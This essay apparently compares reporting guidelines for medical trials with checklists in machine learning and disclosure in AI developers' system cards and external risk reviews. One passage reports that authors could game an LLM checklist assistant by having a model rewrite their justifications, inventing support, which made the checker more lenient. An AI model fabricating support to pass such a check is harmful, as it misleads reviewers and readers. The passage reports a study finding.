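The well-reported trials look better on all three measures, but the comparison is partly circular. The assessors judged both the reporting and the methods from the same papers, so they could not credit a trial with concealment that its paper didn't describe. This matters for intention-to-treat analysis, where the median score was nearly the same for the 33 trials that used it (15.0) and the 14 that analysed patients by the treatment they actually received (14.5). The other 13 trials apparently couldn't be classified, probably because their reports were thin, and they probably lowered the share of low-scoring trials credited with intention-to-treat analysis.

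Editors' decisions are another hint that complete reporting and sound methods go together. In the trial of expert checking at *BMJ Open*, Blanco and colleagues found that the six manuscripts the journal rejected after peer review had covered an average of 2.7 of the eight items at submission, compared with 5.2 for the other 18. Perhaps the rejected trials were weaker, but reviewers may also dislike a manuscript whose methods they can't work out.

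A more specific test is *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer*. Biased reporting of side effects was less likely in trials that described the radiotherapy adequately, but biased reporting of the main efficacy results was not. The sample was small, and the study compared one aspect of reporting with another, so it is weak evidence of how well the investigators ran their trials.

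The strongest argument for treating thin reporting as a warning comes from studies of effect sizes. Meta-epidemiological studies compare the trials within each of many meta-analyses to see whether trials with a particular weakness find larger benefits. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) gathered these studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* and concluded that trials overestimate effects when they fail to optimise randomisation or to blind patients and outcome assessors. However, some individual studies of allocation concealment found clear exaggeration, while others found none.

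*Determining the efficacy and safety of acupuncture for the treatment of menstrual migraine* quotes an estimate that trials with "unclear or inadequate" concealment overestimate effects by 18% on average (5 to 29%). That category combines trials known to have poor concealment with trials that didn't report it clearly. Suppose poor concealment exaggerates effects by 20%, good concealment doesn't exaggerate them, and 40% of the unclear trials had good concealment. The unclear trials would then exaggerate effects by 12% on average. Unclear reporting would be a useful warning about the group as a whole, even though 40% of the trials in it were sound.

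Looking only at trials that reported inadequate concealment would help. *Adequacy and reporting of allocation concealment*, a review of trials in four general medical journals, found that P values averaged 0.022 in inadequately concealed trials and 0.052 in adequately concealed ones. The odds of a significant result were 1.8 times as high without adequate concealment, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 3.7, so this sample provides only weak evidence.

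Mhaskar and colleagues could check whether effect sizes were related to trial quality, judged by both the reported and the actual methods. They used the hazard ratio for death, which compares how fast patients die in the two groups and is below 1 when the new treatment prolongs life. Poor reporting of allocation concealment was associated with effects exaggerated by 6% (ratio of hazard ratios 0.94, 0.88 to 0.99). They also attributed a 24% exaggeration to poor reporting of blinding (1.24, 1.05 to 1.43). When they judged quality by the actual methods, they found no association with effect size.

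They concluded that judging trials by their reports can mislead, but their analysis has two problems. Of the ratios for concealment and blinding, one is above 1 and the other is below it. If the team calculated both the same way, one of them means that poorly reported trials found smaller benefits. *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, a conference abstract by Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues on the same trials, gave the same two ratios, so a misprint in one text doesn't explain the discrepancy.

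The lack of an association with actual quality is also hard to interpret. If nearly all the trials had good methods, there were few bad ones to compare them with. Death is difficult to misjudge, so blinding matters less for it than for an outcome such as pain. The finding therefore does not contradict evidence that poor methods exaggerate effects elsewhere.

### Whether guidelines improve the research itself

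A guideline could improve how studies are run if investigators choose better methods because they know they will have to disclose them. Experiments on submitted manuscripts can't detect this effect, because the trials in those manuscripts are already over.

Long-run trends are more relevant but don't identify a cause. The share of trials with clearly inadequate concealment fell as reporting improved, but that could be due to better training or larger research teams. The radiotherapy group's trials had sound methods even before CONSORT appeared in 1996, so good practice can develop without a guideline. (Soares and colleagues still expected CONSORT to improve the conduct of later trials, since it highlights much of what a good trial needs.)

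Protocols are better evidence than papers because they describe what investigators intend to do. *Worldwide trends in volume and quality of published protocols of randomized controlled trials* (van Rosmalen, Alldinger and colleagues, 2017) tracked the number and methodological quality of protocols published over the decade from September 2001. But even a clear improvement in published protocols might mean only that investigators planned the same methods as before and described them better. Teams that publish their protocols are also probably more careful than most.

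A convincing test would have to start before the research. A funder could randomly choose half of its successful applicants to receive a guideline and help with using it while they plan their trials. Years later, assessors who didn't know which trials had received the help would check the randomisation records to see whether staff could have predicted the next assignment. They would use these records rather than score the papers because investigators who had studied the guideline would describe any method more fully. Such a trial would be slow and would need access to internal records, which may be why the experiments on guidelines have assessed the text of papers instead.

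*Ideas generated from workshops and focus groups* recommends that guidelines ask about methods in neutral terms, because prescribing methods can discourage authors from being candid. For example, "describe how you determined your sample size" is better than "report your sample size calculation", because an author who did no calculation can answer it truthfully. Someone planning a first trial learns less from the neutral wording, but the explanatory papers can partly fill this gap.

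### Checklist totals as quality scores

Guideline developers distinguish reporting from methods, but many people who use their checklists do not. *Uses and misuses of the STROBE statement* (da Costa, Cevallos and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 100 articles that cited STROBE, the guideline for reporting observational studies. Of the 32 observational studies, 26 used it properly, as a guide to reporting, and three used it as a guide to designing or conducting the study. Of the 19 systematic reviews, ten (53%) used it to assess the methodological quality of the studies they included, and only five used it to assess reporting.

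With only 19 reviews, the true share could be from about 29% to 76%. The share also applies only to reviews that cite STROBE, and most reviews of observational studies may not mention it. The mistake was evidently not limited to beginners, since five of the ten reviews had an author from a department of epidemiology or public health, though none was a Cochrane review. da Costa and colleagues suggest that reviewers turned to STROBE because no tool for judging observational studies was generally accepted. They also cite an analysis that found similar misuse in 4% to 10% of articles citing CONSORT.

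In one of the ten, a review of dengue fever, the reviewers added their own questions to STROBE and calculated the percentage of applicable items that each study addressed. They called this percentage the quality score and excluded studies below 50%. *A quality analysis of clinical anaesthesia study protocols from the Chinese clinical trials registry* similarly classed a protocol as high quality if it adequately reported more than half of the SPIRIT sub-items, and four of 126 qualified. Under such a rule, a detailed plan for a badly designed trial would count as high quality.

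Suppose a reviewer uses a 25-item checklist to score two equally large trials of a drug that has no effect on survival.

- Trial A assigned patients by alternation. Staff could see what was coming and steered sicker patients away from the drug, so the death rate was ten percentage points lower on the drug. The authors describe the alternation openly, leave out only the funding, and score 24.
- Trial B used central randomisation and blinded everyone. It found no difference in deaths. The paper is short, leaves out ten items, including concealment, and scores 15.

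| What the reviewer does | Estimated effect on the death rate |
|---|---|
| Gives both trials equal weight | −5 points |
| Weights each trial by its checklist score | −6.2 points |
| Excludes trials that score below 70% | −10 points |
| Excludes trials with a known serious flaw in their methods | 0 points |

Weighting by the score makes the estimate worse than ignoring quality, and the 70% threshold removes the only sound trial. A 50% threshold like the one in the dengue review would keep both trials. Adding a few paragraphs to trial B's paper could raise its score from 15 to 25 without changing anything about the trial. Giving more points to the items on randomisation wouldn't solve the problem, because trial A earns those points by describing its alternation.

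### How a risk-of-bias assessment differs

A risk-of-bias assessment starts from the ways a result could be wrong. Version 2 of Cochrane's tool for randomised trials covers five of them: the randomisation process, departures from the assigned treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of outcomes, and selective reporting of results. Reviewers judge each one as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". Assigning participants by alternation is a serious problem under the first heading, however clearly the paper describes it. Under STROBE's first item, authors should indicate the study's design in the title. This helps people searching for studies but, as da Costa and colleagues point out, can't influence the result.

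The assessment still depends on reporting, because reviewers can judge only what they know. *Adjunctive Use of Platelet‐Rich Plasma With Fractional CO2 Laser Versus Standalone Laser Therapy*, a review of treatments for acne scars, rated all seven trials "some concerns" for randomisation because the trial reports did not describe sequence generation and concealment well enough. Some of the trials may have randomised patients properly. Trial B in the example would get the same rating from a reviewer who had only the paper.

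Incomplete reports can also make ratings inconsistent. *The quality of reporting might not reflect the quality of the study* (2012) reports that systematic reviews had judged the same randomised trials differently, and suggests that the way the trials were written up might be one reason. Vale, Tierney and Burdett (2013), in *Can trial quality be reliably assessed from published reports of cancer trials*, examined the reliability of ratings based on the papers for 95 trials. They concluded that such ratings could be unreliable, especially for trials rated "unclear", and that reviewers should ask the investigators for more information. Asking takes time, and investigators may not reply or remember, so a full report from the start is much more useful.

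### Developers who score adherence themselves

In *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (2020), Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues object even to using an unmodified checklist to grade reporting. All four worked at the UK EQUATOR Centre. They point out that one evaluator may call a paper well reported at 70% adherence while another demands 80%, and that two papers with the same total may have left out completely different items. A guideline lists the minimum that readers need, so in principle only 100% adherence is enough, but hardly any published paper would meet that standard.

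Logullo and colleagues also object that, as far as they know, nobody had tested whether reporting checklists work as measurement tools. Before researchers use a questionnaire to measure something like quality of life, they test whether it measures what they intend and whether different people get the same results with it. Logullo and colleagues want developers to publish a separate scoring form with each guideline, as the TRIPOD group did for prediction models, or at least to warn users against scoring with the checklist. STREGA, an extension of STROBE for genetic studies, includes a warning not to screen manuscripts with it to determine a study's quality or validity.

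The developers' practice makes this message harder to get across. Mayo-Wilson notes that the CONSORT and SPIRIT teams say their 2025 guidelines are not tools for assessing the quality of trials, yet some of the same people have published important studies that use such guidelines to assess reporting quality. They also want editors and peer reviewers to check manuscripts against the items. These positions are consistent, because one can measure how completely authors describe a trial without judging the trial. But people use the word "quality" for both kinds of assessment, and a percentage score for "reporting quality" looks much like a grade for the research.

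There is a strong case for official scoring forms, which would make studies of reporting easier to compare. But reviewers who want a quick measure of a study's quality could be more tempted to misuse a reporting score if the guideline's developers had approved it. A form that gave a result for each item but no total would avoid most of that risk and still let researchers track which information authors leave out.

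## Checklists in machine learning and in reports of AI evaluations

Machine-learning researchers have the same reporting problem as trialists, but most of their experiments run on computers, so a reader who has the code and data can often repeat the experiment instead of relying on a description. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers from their descriptions. It succeeded for 63.5% of the results overall, for 85% when the original authors helped, and for 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who knew their results were solid may have been more willing to help, but such a large gap suggests that many papers left out details their authors could easily supply.

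### Conference checklists

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review whole papers much as journals do. In 2019 NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with every submission and again with the final version of accepted papers. The checklist drew heavily on the one used by the *Nature* journals. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they had clearly defined their error bars. The conference also began to expect code with accepted papers but did not require it.

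| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Final papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for accepted papers, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

Code sharing clearly rose, but the checklist probably contributed little. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in the same year, before it adopted the checklist. NeurIPS had also tried an early version of the checklist on its final papers in 2018, and fewer than half of those came with code. The code policies are a more likely cause, though sharing may have been increasing anyway.

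Authors' checklist answers were not always accurate. About 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had provided code at submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. In the remaining cases, some authors may have meant that they would release the code later, and some reviewers may have missed a link. Pineau and colleagues say they could not determine how accurate the answers were.

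The answers also suggest that many authors did not think they needed to report uncertainty. In 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, yet in 36% they marked error bars as "not applicable". At least a quarter of all submissions must therefore have contained experiments for which the authors considered error bars irrelevant.

Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper. Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers. Their design was very unlikely to provide such evidence, because they introduced the checklist, the code policy and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers together, with no comparison group.

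Conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, introduced a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four of these conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist but did not have to report any of the items on it. Reviewers could see the answers, but readers of the published papers could not.

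Authors answered "yes" to 62.7% of the questions. Several of the items with a "yes" rate below half matter a great deal for judging a result:

- a link to the code;
- the running time;
- the number of trials used to search for good settings;
- summary statistics of the results, such as the mean, variance or error bars.

Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, perhaps because careful researchers both do better work and report it more fully. Some items also don't apply to theoretical papers, so the number of "yes" answers partly reflects the type of paper. For a single item, the acceptance rate among submissions with a "yes" was on average only 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate.

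The pattern does not hold for the 664 submissions whose authors answered "yes" to everything. Their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 points below the average for their conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get past the form, which would fit what researchers say about medical checklists. But much of the gap could also be due to new data collection. One item asks authors who collected new data to describe how they did it, so an author who answers "yes" to everything is also reporting new data. Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the others.

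In 14% of the submissions that collected new data, the authors answered that they had not described how they collected it. The conferences accepted 29% of the papers whose authors answered that they had neither described the collection nor shared the data, even though reviewers had almost nothing by which to judge that part of the work.

Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from 2018. Eight of the ten comparable items had higher rates after the checklist was introduced. However, the later figures come from authors rating their own papers. Suppose 45% of the 2018 papers reported an item, and 60% of later authors claimed to report it. If only 71.5% of those claims were correct, the same share as was confirmed for code at NeurIPS, the true later rate would be 43%, and reporting would not have improved. The self-reported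 rates barely changed across the four conferences.

### A language model that reads the form

At NeurIPS 2024, authors could have a language model check their checklist answers before they submitted. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 each paper with the author's answer to one of the 15 checklist questions and the justification for that answer. The model commented on whether the answer matched the paper and suggested improvements. Only the authors saw its comments.

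Authors used the assistant 234 times, for 184 different papers. Of the 63 people who completed surveys before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. They had volunteered to try it, and most users did not answer the second survey. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. The assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission, and on 12 or more for over half of them, which makes it hard for authors to tell serious omissions from trivial ones.

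Many of the changes were to the checklist form and not necessarily to the paper. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper a second time, and in 39 of these they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, while six planned to add details about experiments, datasets or computing. The team did not compare the final papers with papers whose authors hadn't used the assistant, so we don't know whether it made papers more complete.

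Goldberg and colleagues also showed that authors could game the assistant. When a language model rewrote the justifications, inventing support where necessary, the assistant became considerably more lenient. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but any checker that gives weight to the author's account can be manipulated this way. The risk is larger if a conference uses the checker's verdict to reject papers, because authors then have a reason to cheat.

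### What AI developers disclose

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish much of their evidence outside conferences. They usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the largest recurring measurement of what developers disclose. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products build on.) The index covers far more than system cards, including the energy used in training and the protection of whistleblowers.

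The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two raters judged each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.75. The average score was 41. IBM scored highest at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest at 14.

| Topic | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | IBM |
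|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Capabilities and their evaluation | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks and their evaluation | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety measures in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM may have had less to protect than its competitors. It put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, which is small by industry standards.

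The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues describe the sharp fall in 2025 as a reversal of earlier progress, but much of it could come from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised, often to make them stricter. For example, companies used to get credit for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but now they have to list the capabilities they specifically trained the model for.

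The new indicators alone could lower the average score. If companies scored 58% on the 45 indicators with a predecessor, as in 2024, and 27% on the 55 new ones, their average would be 41, even though they had not become any less open. The revised STARD checklist caused the same problem.

The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 45.

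The source of the information changed too. In 2024 every company in the index prepared a report on its own practices. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers had to search public documents for the other six. They also used an AI agent to search. It found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. The final scores used both sets of findings, but since each search missed so much, both may have missed some of the same information.

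Some of the 17-point drop probably comes from companies disclosing less. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, although both submitted reports in both years. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. But without a score for the same companies on the same indicators, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to reduced disclosure.

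### What is missing from evaluation reports

Developers usually publish the results of their evaluations but leave out much of what readers need to interpret them. Four indicators cover capabilities:

- which capabilities the developer trained for;
- the results of its evaluations;
- the code and prompts that would let others repeat them;
- how far the training data overlap with the test questions.

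Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each met one of the four, presumably the one on results.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. Such overlap can inflate a score. Suppose a test has 200 questions, 60 of which were in the training data. A model that answers 54 of those 60 correctly, and 70 of the other 140, scores 62%. On the questions it hasn't seen, it scores only 50%, which is a better guide to how it will do on new problems. A reader can't work out the 50% from the 62% alone.

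No company published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of the safety measures in its model. Wan and colleagues gave credit for reproducibility only if the code and prompts were public. Prompts matter because the wording of a question and the tools a model can use may change its score considerably. A developer could have a good reason to keep some prompts private, for example if they contain detailed questions about biological weapons, but they would still count as missing in the index.

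None of the index's indicators directly covers the number of runs, the uncertainty of a result, how well people do on the same test, or how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance (elicitation), so a company could get full marks for evaluating risks without reporting any of these. Weak elicitation is particularly important in safety tests because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. The conference checklists did include uncertainty, and it was among the items that authors reported least.

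System cards differ a great deal. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's cards, thezvi finds that the card lacks many things Anthropic includes in its own. This is one reader's impression, but it fits the 2025 index, in which Anthropic met nearly every indicator that OpenAI met and several others.

Lack of space can't explain many of these gaps. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the cards of 28 models from nine developers into trading cards for comparison, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. That is enough room to report the number of runs behind each result, but the length also makes a missing detail harder to notice, especially if the developer has put some of the information in a separate document.

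### Who checks a developer's report

A trial report has to get past a journal's editor and peer reviewers. An AI developer writes and publishes its own system card without needing a journal to accept it. Outside researchers can criticise the card afterwards, but they usually can't see the evidence behind it unless the developer lets them.

Developers invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add to the evidence for them. But testing a model is different from checking a report about it. An outside team can measure how well a model writes computer viruses without checking whether the developer's report gives the number of runs.

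METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews resemble an editor's comparison of a manuscript with a checklist, except that METR can also see some of the underlying evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a report from February 2026, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

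A later review shows why such access matters. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research too quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had accelerated significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, and added that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

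The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. A factor of two also mattered to the reviewers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. A requirement to report each estimate with its uncertainty, as CONSORT has for a trial's main result, would have exposed the gap without access to private documents.

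In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team much closer access, similar to that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in Anthropic. The METR team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

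The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. At 40 hours a week, the work took about 1,100 hours, while the expert at *BMJ Open* needed less than an hour and a half per manuscript. METR was investigating the company's research as well as its reporting, so the difference reflects the size of the task more than METR's efficiency.

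METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before on the main measure, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Developers' own reports often lack this kind of detail, which lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the method.

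Most of the other evidence stayed private. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

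OpenAI's terms were stricter in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated its GPT-5.6 Sol model under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. A company could use such a condition to block an unwelcome finding without readers ever learning of it. METR disclosed the condition at the top of the post, and nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI used it this way. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, that allow them to publish independently. OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

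These checks also depend on the developer's consent. Wan and colleagues found that only some of the companies in their index let outsiders evaluate a model before its release. A medical author can't publish in a journal without letting an editor examine the manuscript, but a developer can publish a system card without letting outsiders check it.

### Neglected or withheld

Information can be missing from a report because nobody thought to include it or because the developer wants to keep it private. If a system card doesn't give the number of runs, readers can't tell from the card which reason applies, but one way to find out is to ask the developer.

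When the index team first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was innocuous, such as that a company had not used human labour to create its training data. In 2025 the team sent every company its draft scores, and the companies then clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by almost ten points. Companies evidently had no strong objection to disclosing these things, so neglect better explains the earlier gaps. Authors at *BMJ Open* responded similarly when an expert told them exactly what was missing.

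Other gaps persist after repeated requests. Companies have scored badly on training data in every edition of the index, and Wan and colleagues point to the copyright lawsuits that several developers face. A detailed list of data sources could help the plaintiffs. Companies also regard computing power as a competitive advantage, and the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

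Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Withholding a pathogen recipe protects the public, but withholding training details mainly protects the company, unless faster progress by its competitors is itself dangerous. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim could protect the public or the company.

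Some information may be missing because it doesn't exist. The indicator on overlap between training and test data covers both whether the developer measures the overlap and whether it discloses the result. A company that never measured it has no result to publish, just as a trialist who never calculated a sample size has no calculation to report. That company scores zero, as does one that measured the overlap but didn't publish the result, so the index can't distinguish them, though an evaluator with access to internal records could.
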